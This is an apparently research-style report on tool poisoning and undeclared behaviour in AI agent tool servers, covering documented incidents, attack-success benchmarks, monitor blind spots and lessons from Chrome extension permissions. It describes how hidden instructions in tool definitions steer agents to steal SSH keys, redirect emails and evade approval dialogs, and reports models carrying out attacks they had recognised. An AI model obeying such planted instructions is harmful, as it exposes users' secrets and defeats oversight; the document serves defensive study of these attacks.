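Most of these mismatches look like careless work, although none of the studies established the developers' intentions. Wang and colleagues describe a habit of writing the code first and the description last. Overclaiming, the most common subtype in the Fudan study, often means that a developer described a feature but never built it, which does little to help anyone hide an effect.

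The same kinds of fault appear in software whose developers had no reason to deceive anyone. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examined the simulated tools that researchers use to test agents. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for security research, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change something behaved differently from their descriptions. A tool for cancelling calendar events was supposed to remove them from the calendar, but it only changed their status, and they still appeared in listings. A car rental tool failed to store a booking's end time but included it in the success message, so a monitor reading that message would have seen false confirmation that the time was stored.

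Careless mismatches are so common that finding one is only weak evidence of malice. Suppose, for illustration, that one tool in 1,000 is malicious and that every malicious tool has a mismatch. If 13% of honest tools also have one, a mismatch raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to only about 0.8%. Checking for mismatches can also miss deliberate attacks, because a poisoned description may match the tool's code perfectly.

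A careless mismatch between a tool's description and its behaviour can still do harm. In the earlier example, the possible loss was 1,000 times the benefit of a call, so the monitor should block any call with more than about a 0.1% chance of causing that loss. If 2.5% of tools have undeclared side effects, and one in ten of those tools does that much damage, the chance is 0.25%, and the monitor should block the call even if every tool author is honest.

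### Closed remote services

The code studies leave out closed remote services, and this gap is large and growing. By Afsar's count, the share of servers in the official registry that are available only remotely rose from 42.6% in mid-July 2026 to 49.7% in late August. His own test covered a type of server that made up 30.7% of the registry.

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) asked all 9,234 remote servers in the official registry for their tool lists in July 2026. Just over half returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tool definitions. The researchers called none of the tools and had no code to compare with the definitions. A single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools, so any average across them would largely reflect that publisher's habits.

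Nobody knows whether mismatches are more or less common among closed services than in public code. Large companies may maintain their descriptions better, but outside readers can't catch their mistakes. An unchanged description is also weak evidence of accuracy. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found that only 3.3% of registry descriptions changed within 30 days, but did not observe whether the tools' behaviour had changed. Test calls can expose some mismatches, but Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program that recorded the simulated system's full internal state before and after each call, which users of a remote service can't do.

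## What the tool-poisoning incidents showed

Most inaccurate tool descriptions seem to result from carelessness, but some people build tools to attack the users who connect them. Security researchers documented several such attacks between April 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, the attacker put hostile instructions in text that the agent or the user would read, and a monitor could read that text too. In the Postmark case, the attacker changed only the code, so the tool definition did not reveal the change.

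### Invariant Labs' demonstrations, April 2025

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), in which the security company attacked Cursor, a popular coding assistant. In the first experiment, a malicious server offered a tool for adding two numbers. The tool's definition included an extra text argument and hidden instructions to fill it with the contents of private files. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read a settings file that often holds passwords for other tool servers, and the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers. It then sent both to the malicious server in the tool call.

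An automated monitor would have had plenty of evidence. The tool's description mentioned private files, which a tool for adding numbers doesn't need, and the call's arguments contained the key. Cursor asked the user for confirmation, but its dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid the key, even in the expanded view.

In the second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that sends email. In the malicious addition tool's definition, they now falsely stated that every email had to go to the attacker's address for technical reasons. The agent sent emails there even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this technique shadowing. A monitor that checks only calls to the untrusted server would miss the theft, because the agent sends the email through the trusted one. A monitor could instead check every call and compare each email's recipient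 with the user's request.

A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated a server that attacks only after the user has approved it. The server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time it started, it replaced the tool's description with instructions about a trusted WhatsApp server. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker in an ordinary-looking WhatsApp message. Cursor showed the message for approval, but the stolen text was far off to the right, and the window hid its scroll bar. Running the malicious server in a sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the server's code did nothing harmful.

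*Jumping the line*, published the same month by Trail of Bits, another security company, explains that asking the user to approve each call comes late because a poisoned tool definition can influence the agent before it calls anything. Approval can still stop the harmful call that follows, but only if the user recognises it as harmful, and people often use AI assistants for tasks they don't know well.

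Both companies attacked their own test systems, so their experiments showed that the attacks work but not that anyone had used them against a real victim.

### The Postmark case, September 2025

Postmark sends email on behalf of other companies' software. In September 2025, a developer published a package called `postmark-mcp` on npm. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not put an MCP server of its own on npm. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the developer copied the code of Postmark's official server from GitHub. He released fifteen clean versions, then added a single line in version 1.0.16 that blind-copied each email to his own address.

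*Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, an analysis by Snyk, another security company, shows the code of a later version. The `sendEmail` tool had a name and an input schema but no prose description. The schema listed the recipient, subject, body and a few optional fields, but no field for blind copies. After each call, the tool reported success and repeated the named recipient and the subject. Apart from the added blind copy, Snyk found no notable difference between the malicious version and the last clean one, so a monitor would have received the same tool definition and the same kind of result from both.

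The same code also turned on tracking of message opens and link clicks. The tool's definition didn't mention this either, and the clean version apparently had the same tracking. If so, the tool had an undeclared effect before it became malicious. Even a monitor that could detect undeclared effects would have had to distinguish routine tracking from theft.

Koi's automated system flagged a suspicious change in the package's behaviour, and its researchers then found the line of code that caused it. They could inspect the code because users installed and ran the server themselves as a package. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without explanation, but the copies already on users' machines kept working. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

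Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but this one had a much shorter record. Snyk dates the first version to September 15, and The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) dates the malicious one to September 17. All fifteen clean versions therefore came out within about two days, so the number of past releases is a poor measure of how far to trust a tool.

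The harm is also less certain than it may seem from some of the published numbers. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, or 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily in total. Only the download figures are measurements. Some of those downloads were of clean versions, and others may have come from automated systems that never sent an email. The altered tool would certainly have copied every message sent with it, but none of these accounts names an affected organisation or counts the emails actually taken.

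### Malicious add-ons in ClawHub, early 2026

ClawHub is a marketplace for skills, which are add-ons for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that runs on the user's own computer. A skill consists of written instructions and sometimes scripts. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of the 2,857 skills there were malicious, 335 of them from a single campaign. By February 16, the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, attributes 314 malicious skills to one publisher. Koi's and VirusTotal's counts probably overlap, since both investigations found the same malware files.

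Most of these skills told users to install another program first, and that program stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. VirusTotal examined one skill that contained almost no code, and no antivirus program flagged it. A monitor could have read the instructions, but if the user installed the program by hand, there would have been no tool call to review. Two other skills were closer to the Postmark case, with working code for searching a prediction market and an added line that gave the attacker control of the computer whenever someone ran a search. Koi and VirusTotal counted published skills, which doesn't show how many computers the attackers infected.

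### The invoice case, June 2026

In June 2026, Microsoft used the example of a finance team's agent to illustrate how tool poisoning could work inside a company. The team builds the agent with Microsoft's Copilot Studio and connects it to the company's vendor records and email, and to an outside MCP server that checks suppliers' bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the outside server, but nobody does a separate security review.

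Later, a developer updates that server. The tool's name and the summary that users see stay the same, but the description that the agent reads now contains hidden instructions for it to summarise the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach the summary to its request, supposedly to help detect fraud. In some configurations, the new description takes effect without another approval. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the invoice summary along with the normal request. The server returns a plausible answer and passes the summary to the attacker.

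Microsoft points out that each of the agent's actions is within its permissions, so the default alerts may not go off. A well-placed monitor could still catch the attack, since it would have the new description, an unusual search for 30 invoices and a call with an extra argument full of financial data. It would need to compare these with the description the manager approved and with the analyst's question before the call went out.

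Microsoft says that attackers used these techniques against a growing range of enterprise agents in 2026, but it gives no details of any affected organisation. The invoice case is a worked example of an attack and doesn't establish that any company lost its records this way.

### The Deadbugz case, August 2026

On August 10, 2026, a single GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) linked the requests to a malicious tool server. Seventeen would have added the server to a project's settings, four would have made the project run a hidden file on the user's machine, and two were submissions to directories or lists of tools.

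The server offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it, and both worked normally at first. It counted each client's calls, and after the third it began to return different tool definitions and altered prompts, which are ready-made instructions that an MCP server can offer. The new text contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud passwords and other secrets, and to hide this from the user. A brief inspection would have found only the harmless version.

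A server that does this breaks MCP's July 2026 rule against changing the tool list as a side effect of other requests. A monitor could have detected the change only by fetching the definitions again and comparing them with the old ones, for instance using the stored fingerprints that Fogel recommends.

The delay may have made the attack less reliable as well as harder to detect. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested twelve common ways of building an agent in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* and found that all of them request the tool list at most once per session. Such an agent might not receive the poisoned definitions until a later session, and then only if the server still had a record of the earlier calls. The altered prompts could reach it sooner, but only if the client requested a prompt.

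Fogel, of Pillar Security, triggered the change with harmless text requests and confirmed that the responses matched the server's public source code. When Fogel reviewed the 23 pull requests, 19 were closed and four were still open, and no project had merged any of them through GitHub. The attempt to spread the server was real, but Fogel reports no stolen secrets or confirmed victims.

### Attacks in the code and attacks in the definition

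Tool poisoning and a backdoor in a tool's code are different attacks, and a monitor can catch one but not the other. People sometimes treat all of these incidents as tool poisoning. Snyk, for example, responded to the Postmark case by recommending its scanner for poisoned tools, while acknowledging that the attacker had used a backdoor in the code.

A poisoned tool definition does harm by changing what the agent does. The evidence is in the definition itself and often in the agent's later calls, such as a private key in an argument or the wrong recipient for an email. A monitor that reads definitions perfectly can stop the attack if it has the current version, and so can an agent that ignores the hostile instructions.

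In the Postmark case, the tool's definition contained nothing hostile and the agent did what the user asked. A monitor that read definitions perfectly would have approved the malicious version along with the clean ones. The evidence was in places the monitor doesn't normally see, such as the package's code and the email service's logs. Koi advised users to search those logs for the developer's domain.

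An attacker who runs a server can combine the two methods. In the invoice case, the poisoned description leads the agent to send the financial records to the server, and the server's code then forwards them. A monitor may be able to stop the agent from sending the records, but it can't see the server forward them.

### How often poisoned definitions succeed

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of how often agents obey poisoned tool definitions. They took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote 1,348 test cases. In each case, they gave the model an ordinary user request, the real tools and a poisoned tool. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the real tools to carry out the poisoned tool's hidden instructions.

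MCPTox, a benchmark for tool-poisoning attacks, tested 16 models in 20 settings, with four models run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. On average, 36.5% of attacks succeeded. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable, at 72.8%. Models almost never recognised the attack and refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at below 3%.

The most effective attacks, which succeeded 46.7% of the time, changed a detail of something the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. Attacks that made the agent take an unrelated action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. This is a problem for monitors, because a call to the right tool with one wrong argument looks more normal than a call to the wrong tool.

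More capable models were often more vulnerable in this test, apparently because they were better at following instructions. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B from 23.7% to 58.5%. The wording of an attack also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues put hostile text from an older prompt injection test in tool descriptions, it almost never worked. A low success rate can therefore mean that the model is resistant or that the attack was badly written.

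MCPTox counted the calls that models tried to make, without checking whether they would have done any damage. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli also ran the tools. They tested 18 models through a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface and in eleven agent frameworks, which are software libraries that connect a model to its tools. Each agent had access to an honest server, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate server recorded anything the agent sent to the attacker's address. With 45 attack scenarios, there were 9,720 combinations of model, setup and scenario.

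Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a valid result, or 22.9%. The strength of the evidence varied:

| Evidence of success | Cases | Share of valid results |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's address | 255 | 2.8% |
| The agent contacted the address without sending the secret | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent made a harmful call, but nothing reached the address | 1,371 | 14.9% |

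The 2.8% figure understates the danger, since many of the other calls failed to reach the address only because of how the researchers built the test. In 1,067 cases, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that recorded the request but didn't forward anything. A real attacker running that server would have received whatever the agent put in the call. But the 22.9% figure includes 290 cases in which the agent only read a file it shouldn't have.

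The choice of model mattered far more than anything else. The table gives the success rates for ten of the 18.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

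Anthropic's newer models were much more resistant than its older ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description as the reason, whereas refusals had been rare in MCPTox. But newer models aren't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 was twice as vulnerable as Mistral Large 2.

Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from carrying it out. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call. A monitor that reads the agent's messages as well as its calls could have used that warning to block the call.

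The two studies used different attacks and counted success differently, so the drop from 36.5% to 22.9% is not a measure of progress. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, succeeded 70.9% of the time in MCPTox and 3.6% of the time in the later study. The versions may not have been identical, but a gap that large suggests that the result depends heavily on the test. Comparisons between models in the same study are more reliable.

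Even the lowest rates may be too optimistic. Shaikh and Montaruli based their scenarios on published techniques, so some models may have done well because they had seen similar attacks in training. They also used the same text against every model, whereas a real attacker can revise the text until it works. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this process by adjusting a tool's description so that the agent would choose it, then using records of the agent's behaviour to improve the hostile text in the tool's results. An agent running GLM-4.6 called the malicious tool 93.6% of the time, and attacks aimed at stealing data, damaging the agent's environment or derailing its reasoning succeeded 74.4% of the time on average. These attacks used tool results as well as definitions, so the success rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

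The choice of model affects only some of the risk. Suppose one server in 1,000 has a poisoned definition. Using the rates in the table, the chance that a newly connected server successfully attacks the agent is about 0.05% for Amazon Nova Pro and 0.0004% for Claude Fable 5. If instead one email server in 1,000 secretly copies messages, the chance of a successful attack is 0.1% for both models.

### What frameworks and scanners add

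None of the frameworks in the July 2026 tests inspected tool descriptions for hostile instructions. In nine of the twelve setups, the overall attack success rate was between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three differed more because of their design than their security. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it rejects tools with duplicate names, which blocked 14 of the 45 scenarios. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required. The rate for smolagents was 34.4%, possibly because it presents tools to the model as code.

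Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that checks descriptions for suspicious instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Six of those nine mentioned another tool for a legitimate reason, such as recommending it for a different kind of file. The scanner missed attacks that came in a tool's results, and others phrased as company policy or written in another language. Attacks that combined a foreign language with claims about compliance were among the most effective in the study, at 66%. A monitor using a capable language model would probably catch more of these than a list of suspicious phrases, but the study didn't test one.

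The researchers reported the problems to four organisations, and all four declined to treat them as security flaws. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, and the maintainers of the LangChain framework said that validation did not belong in their library. The maintainers of MCP's software kit wrote that "the protection against rug-pulls is host-side review of tool calls". A rug pull is a change to a tool after the user has approved it.

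That reply leaves the job to the monitor. This is reasonable for an attack like Deadbugz if the host has a monitor, because the agent has to make a visible call to read a private key. But most of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined don't require the user's approval before a tool runs. And in the Postmark case, a reviewer would have seen only the email that the user had asked the agent to send.

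## What browser-extension permissions achieved and where they failed

Browser makers had to supervise third-party code long before AI agents began calling tools. A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or checking grammar. Since 2009, Google's Chrome browser has required each extension to declare the permissions it needs and has blocked it from using others. Chrome therefore offers more than 15 years of evidence on how declared permissions work for third-party code.

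Browser-extension permissions have been tried on a very large scale. In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) counted almost 125,000 extensions in Google's marketplace, with more than 1.6 billion active users in total. That total counts each person once for every extension they use.

### From full access to a list of permissions

Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges, so they could read and write any file and start other programs. Chrome's designers wanted to avoid this. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full access. But 76% used unnecessarily powerful programming interfaces, which made it difficult to take the extra access away. The paper proposed a system that gives each extension only the powers it needs, and Google adopted it for Chrome.

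A local tool server today inherits the user's access whether or not its tools need it, much as a Firefox extension did then.

The developer of a Chrome extension packages the code with a file called a manifest. In its documentation for developers, Google gives an example of a secure manifest. It contains a name, a version number, a short description and a list of host permissions, which are the web addresses that the extension may contact:

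```
https://developer.chrome.com/*
https://*.google.com/*
```

The developer can write anything in the description, as with the description of a tool, but the browser enforces the host permissions. If this extension tries to fetch data from a site that isn't on the list, Chrome blocks the request, whether or not the developer is honest. A manifest can also request browser functions, such as access to bookmarks or cookies. Even this example of good practice grants fairly broad access, since the second address pattern includes Gmail.

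When someone installs an extension, Chrome warns them about its more intrusive permissions. If an update adds a permission that needs a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. But Chrome shows no new prompt if the user has already agreed to a broader permission, as Oliver Dunk explained in answer to a developer's question in Lobanov's *Extension new permissions* (2025). An extension that starts with access to every website can therefore begin collecting data from a bank's site without asking again.

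Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes an extension's granted permissions as the maximum it may have. These permissions limit what the extension can do within the browser, but they don't show what it actually does. For example, an ad blocker and an extension that steals passwords can both have permission to read and change every page.

### How well the limits held

In a talk called *Do Static Permission Systems Work?*, Adrienne Porter Felt, a security researcher at Berkeley, said static permission systems have two purposes. They should limit the harm when an attacker exploits a flaw in an honest developer's program, and alert users to malware. Felt argued that both depend on dangerous permissions being uncommon. If every program has them, a flaw in any program is serious and users learn nothing from a warning.

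Chrome limited harm fairly well. Carlini, Felt and Wagner reviewed the 50 most popular extensions and 50 random ones in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012). They watched each extension's network traffic, fed it malicious data, read its source code and confirmed the flaws by building working attacks. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions. In 27 of those extensions, an attacker could take over the core, the part that holds the permissions. The table shows what the attacker would have gained.

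| Most serious access gained | Extensions | Share of the 27 |
|---|---|---|
| The pages of every website | 12 | 44% |
| Private data such as browsing history, or the pages of specific sensitive sites | 8 | 30% |
| Only less sensitive sites, or the ability to annoy the user | 3 | 11% |
| No permissions at all | 4 | 15% |

Without a permission system, an attacker who took over the core of any of these 27 extensions would have gained all the browser's privileges. In the earlier formula, permissions lowered *L*, the loss from a harmful action.

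In a more recent case, permission enforcement kept harmful code from running. Hsu and colleagues found two extensions with identical code, but only one was malicious, because the other, G-Eye, lacked two permissions that the harmful part required. Its developer could activate that part by adding the permissions to the manifest. One of them, `activeTab`, gives temporary access to the page the user is on. It carries no warning, so adding it would not by itself make Chrome ask for consent.

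Carlini and colleagues also found that many developers ignore optional safety measures. Of the 100 extensions, 31 had at least one flaw that resulted from neglecting two simple practices, one of which was using encrypted connections where available. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommended compulsory rules, and calculated that banning two unsafe ways of loading code would have prevented 47 of the 50 most severe vulnerabilities. Google introduced some compulsory restrictions soon afterwards, partly because of the study, whereas MCP's advice on human confirmation is still optional.

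Developers also weakened a boundary that Chrome forced on them. Chrome requires extensions to keep the scripts that touch web pages separate from the extension's core, and it gives those scripts almost no privileges. Carlini and colleagues studied 61 extensions whose page scripts had no known flaws. In 23 of them, an attacker who took over a page script could send messages that made the core use some of its privileges for the attacker. An agent can create the same problem by passing requests between tools, as in Invariant Labs' shadowing attack.

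These results concern honest developers who make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues left out malicious extensions because they thought stopping them required "completely different tactics", such as warnings, scans and user ratings.

### Permissions as a warning sign

A list of permissions could help expose malware if malicious extensions asked for unusual ones, but the evidence that they do is weak. *Is this App Safe?* (2018), a comparison of apps for Facebook, Android and Chrome, cites a 2011 finding by Felt and colleagues that popular Chrome extensions request more permissions. Popular extensions probably request more because they have more features, so a long list of permissions may be a sign of a useful product.

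*Is this App Safe?* also found that Chrome extensions requested only one dangerous permission on average. This count can understate the risk, because a single permission may give an extension access to every website the user visits.

Hsu and colleagues collected the records of extensions in the store between July 2020 and May 2023 and sorted them by whether Google later removed them for malware or for breaking its policies. They added 184 extensions with known vulnerabilities from an earlier study.

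| Group | Extensions | Median number of browser functions requested | Median user rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 10,426 | 4 | 4.997 |
| Policy violations | 15,404 | 2 | 5 |
| Known vulnerabilities | 184 | 4 | 4.571 |
| No known problem | 226,762 | 1 | 5 |

Malicious extensions requested access to more browser functions than other extensions did, but mostly to the same ones. The main exception was permission to see the user's most visited sites, probably because many of them replaced the new tab page.

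The number of permissions an extension requests is a poor filter for malware because harmless extensions are so much more common. Suppose a monitor flags every extension that requests at least four browser functions. It would catch at least half of the malware, or about 5,200 extensions. Assume, for illustration, that only a tenth of the extensions with no known problem request that many. The monitor would also flag about 22,700 of these, and more than four in five of its alerts would be false alarms.

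The lists of websites did differ. Harmless extensions commonly requested permission for all websites, while malicious ones rarely did and often listed many separate Google addresses instead. A quarter of malicious extensions listed at least 198 addresses. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the developers were avoiding the stricter review that Google gives to extensions requesting access to all websites. They also warn that one set of 1,130 nearly identical extensions affected the result.

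### Whether users notice the warnings

Permission systems also rely on users to refuse dangerous requests. The most detailed evidence comes from Android, which used a similar process. Before installing an app, the user saw a list of its permissions and could accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested this process in *Android Permissions*, with an online survey of 308 users in September 2011 and a laboratory study of 25 people the following month.

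In the online survey, the researchers showed each person three warnings, drawn at random from a set of 11, and asked what each warning would allow an app to do. In the laboratory study, they asked people to find and install an app on their own phones. They advertised it only as a study of how people choose and use apps, to avoid making participants more cautious than usual.

In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during a given installation. In the laboratory study, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the online group answered all three questions correctly. Even the researchers misjudged one warning. They wrote a question assuming that the camera permission didn't give access to stored photos, then discovered that every app could view and edit the photo library without any permission.

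In the laboratory study, however, 24% of participants showed a competent but imperfect understanding of permissions, and 20% could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt (2012) said in a message to a web-standards mailing list that about 60% of people look at permissions occasionally. The warnings may therefore deter some people from installing an especially suspicious app, even though most people ignore them most of the time.

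Felt and colleagues hoped that this careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, but users can only warn others about effects they have noticed. The ratings that Hsu and colleagues collected a decade later give little support to the idea, at least for browser extensions. Half of the malicious extensions had no ratings, and the rest scored almost the same as harmless ones.

Asking for consent again after an update can lead users to remove an extension. Maddock, a developer, described losing 50,000 Chrome users after an update that needed more permissions. He only wanted to let his extension open pop-up windows on a website, but the available permission also covered location, microphone and camera. He thought many of those users had stopped using the extension long before and removed it when the prompt reminded them of it. Even if he was right, the experience gives developers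 a reason to ask for broad access at the start, when the user wants the product, so that no later prompts appear.

### When a trusted extension changes

Broad access granted at the start is most dangerous when someone else takes control of the extension. The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with around two million users, saved memory by pausing inactive tabs. *Malware in open-source web extensions* (McConnell, 2021) gives a first-hand account of what happened after its creator, Dean Oemcke, transferred the code repository and store account to a new maintainer in June 2020. Oemcke's announcement mentioned a purchase but didn't identify the buyer.

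In October, the new owner released a version through the Chrome Web Store that didn't match the public code. Shortly before, the owner had added minor features that justified a permission to intercept web requests. The new version downloaded and ran a script from an outside server. The script looked like Open Web Analytics, a legitimate program that measures website traffic, but the server was unrelated to that project. When investigators visited the address directly, they received a harmless copy. They never established exactly what the extension had received, though they feared that the script collected passwords and login cookies.

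About a month later, the owner published a version without the script. Most users apparently never received it, because the malicious version had switched off automatic updates. The clean version kept all the permissions (CNCF, *The Great Suspender*, 2021), so the owner could have put the malicious code back in a later update. Google removed the extension from users' browsers in February 2021, four months after the malicious release.

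McConnell noticed the problem only because he was bored and went looking for a list of changes. Others who found it tended to report it, switch to a safe copy and lose interest, so newer discussions gradually buried the warnings. He also describes the sale of Nano Defender, an extension with more than 200,000 users, to an undisclosed group of developers who immediately began collecting personal data.

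An attacker can also take over an extension without buying it. On December 24, 2024, someone sent a phishing email to the public support address of Cyberhaven, a company that helps businesses prevent data leaks. The email linked to Google's own authorisation page, where an employee gave an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" permission to publish in the Chrome Web Store. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the employee's password was never compromised.

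The employee's account had two-factor authentication and Google's Advanced Protection, a stricter security programme for people at high risk. Google had recommended both in *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (Chromium Blog, 2018) to stop attackers from hijacking developers' accounts. Neither helped, because the employee granted access through the normal process and never received a second security prompt.

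The attacker copied Cyberhaven's extension, added malicious code and submitted it to the store. The altered copy passed Google's security review, and Chrome then installed it automatically for some of Cyberhaven's customers. The new code downloaded a configuration from the attacker's server that named the websites to target. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. If the user was logged in, the extension sent their access token, cookies and advertising account details to the attacker.

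TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords* reports that the malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension was active for about 25 hours. Cyberhaven's security team noticed it after about 22 hours. Few extension publishers would have reacted so quickly on Christmas Day, but the attackers still had enough time to steal the data.

Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) cites an investigation by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton that identified more than 30 other extensions the same campaign may have compromised. These extensions exposed over 2.6 million users in total, though the attackers did not necessarily take data from all of them. DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign* (2025) concluded that the campaign had been going on for months.

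In all these cases, the user had judged the extension correctly when they installed it. The new owner or attacker then inherited the user's trust and the permissions granted with it.

### Restricting access to websites

Google has tried to make broad permissions less dangerous. Since Chrome 70, released in 2018, users have been able to restrict an extension to certain websites or require a click before it can read the current page. Developers can also request `activeTab` instead of permanent access, or make some permissions optional and ask for them when the user first needs a feature. A person who has just clicked "save to bookmarks" has a better idea of why an extension needs access to bookmarks than someone reading a list of permissions before installing it.

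These measures limit what some extensions can do. If a coupon finder runs only when clicked, a criminal who buys the extension can't use it to read the user's email unless the user clicks it on their email page. The measures limit an ad blocker much less, because it has to work on every page.

The 2018 controls also left the decision to users, most of whom pay little attention to permissions. Google has since tested a menu that lets an extension ask for access to a site when the user has withheld it, according to its *Prepare your extension as we begin testing a new extensions menu*. The menu makes extensions with limited access easier to use, but it also gives developers another chance to ask for more access. The effect on theft is hard to judge because it is unclear how many people restrict their extensions.

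### Reviewing extensions in the store

Store review relies less on users. In *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015) described WebEval, the system Google used to find malware in its store. Over three years, they detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. They measured a detection rate of 96.5% and removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation. Fewer than 100 extensions escaped immediate detection and infected users.

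In 2018, Google added stricter review for extensions with powerful permissions and banned obfuscated code, which developers have deliberately made hard to read. More than 70% of the malicious and policy-violating extensions it was blocking contained such code, according to the Chromium Blog. The ban made reviewers' work easier, but a developer can still hide a harmful line in readable code.

The later figures are less encouraging. Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update before they were removed. They counted 280 million users of malicious extensions, or 346 million when they included extensions with policy violations or known vulnerabilities. Again, they couldn't tell when the same person had installed more than one of these extensions.

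The 380-day average is compatible with Jagpal and colleagues' 25 minutes, because half of the malware can disappear almost at once while a small remainder stays for years and pulls up the average. Hsu and colleagues regard their figure as a minimum, since an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the figure could be too high for some extensions, because one that loads code from elsewhere can become malicious later without another update. Together, the two studies suggest that review removes a great deal of obvious malware, but that the malware it misses can reach very large numbers of people.

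Google's reviewers also seem to have missed simple comparisons between extensions. Nine screenshot extensions contained the same background script. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had received an update in that time. If the reviewers had searched for copies after the first removal, they could have checked the other eight immediately.

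### The ban on remotely hosted code

Reviewers can assess an extension only if the code they read is the code that will run. Manifest V3, the version of Chrome's extension rules that Google released in 2020, therefore requires all of an extension's logic to be in the package the developer submits, according to Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3*. An extension can no longer load and run a script from the developer's server, even if the script belongs to a well-known library.

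Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* explains that the ban on remotely hosted code covers anything the browser executes, such as JavaScript, but not data. The few exceptions include tools for running scripts that users supply and a debugging function that displays a warning bar while in use. A Chrome Web Store notice to developers adds that outside data must not contain logic, and that a reader should be able to work out everything an extension does from its submitted code.

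This rule would have made the attack on The Great Suspender's users much harder to hide. The new owner would have had to put the malicious script in the package, where Google and outside researchers could read it. McConnell notes that the rule wouldn't have blocked the attack on Nano Defender's users.

Cyberhaven's attacker also included the code for stealing data in the extension package, and needed only a configuration from outside that specified which site to target and where to send the results. A ban on remote code doesn't cover such a configuration, because it is data. Reviewers could have read the code that used it, but they approved the extension.

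No one has clearly measured how much malware the ban has prevented. The data from Hsu and colleagues end in May 2023, and almost 62% of extensions were still using the previous version of the rules that July. Dark Reading's *Malicious Chrome Extensions Skate Past Google's Updated Security* reports that malicious extensions can still steal cookies and browsing history fairly easily under the new rules. This is unsurprising, since many legitimate extensions need the same access.

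### What carries over to tool servers

Chrome's permissions work because the browser controls what an extension can access. When an extension tries to read a cookie, the browser checks the extension's manifest for permission. Often no component checks a tool server's actions in this way.

| | Chrome extension | Local tool server | Remote tool server |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits its powers | The browser, using the manifest | The user's own account, unless someone adds a sandbox | The operator's systems and the credentials it receives |
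| What outsiders can inspect | The packaged code | The installed code, but not any service it contacts | Tool definitions and the results of calls |
| What happens when the code changes | Store review, with new consent if permissions widen | Depends on how the user installs updates | The operator can change it at any time |
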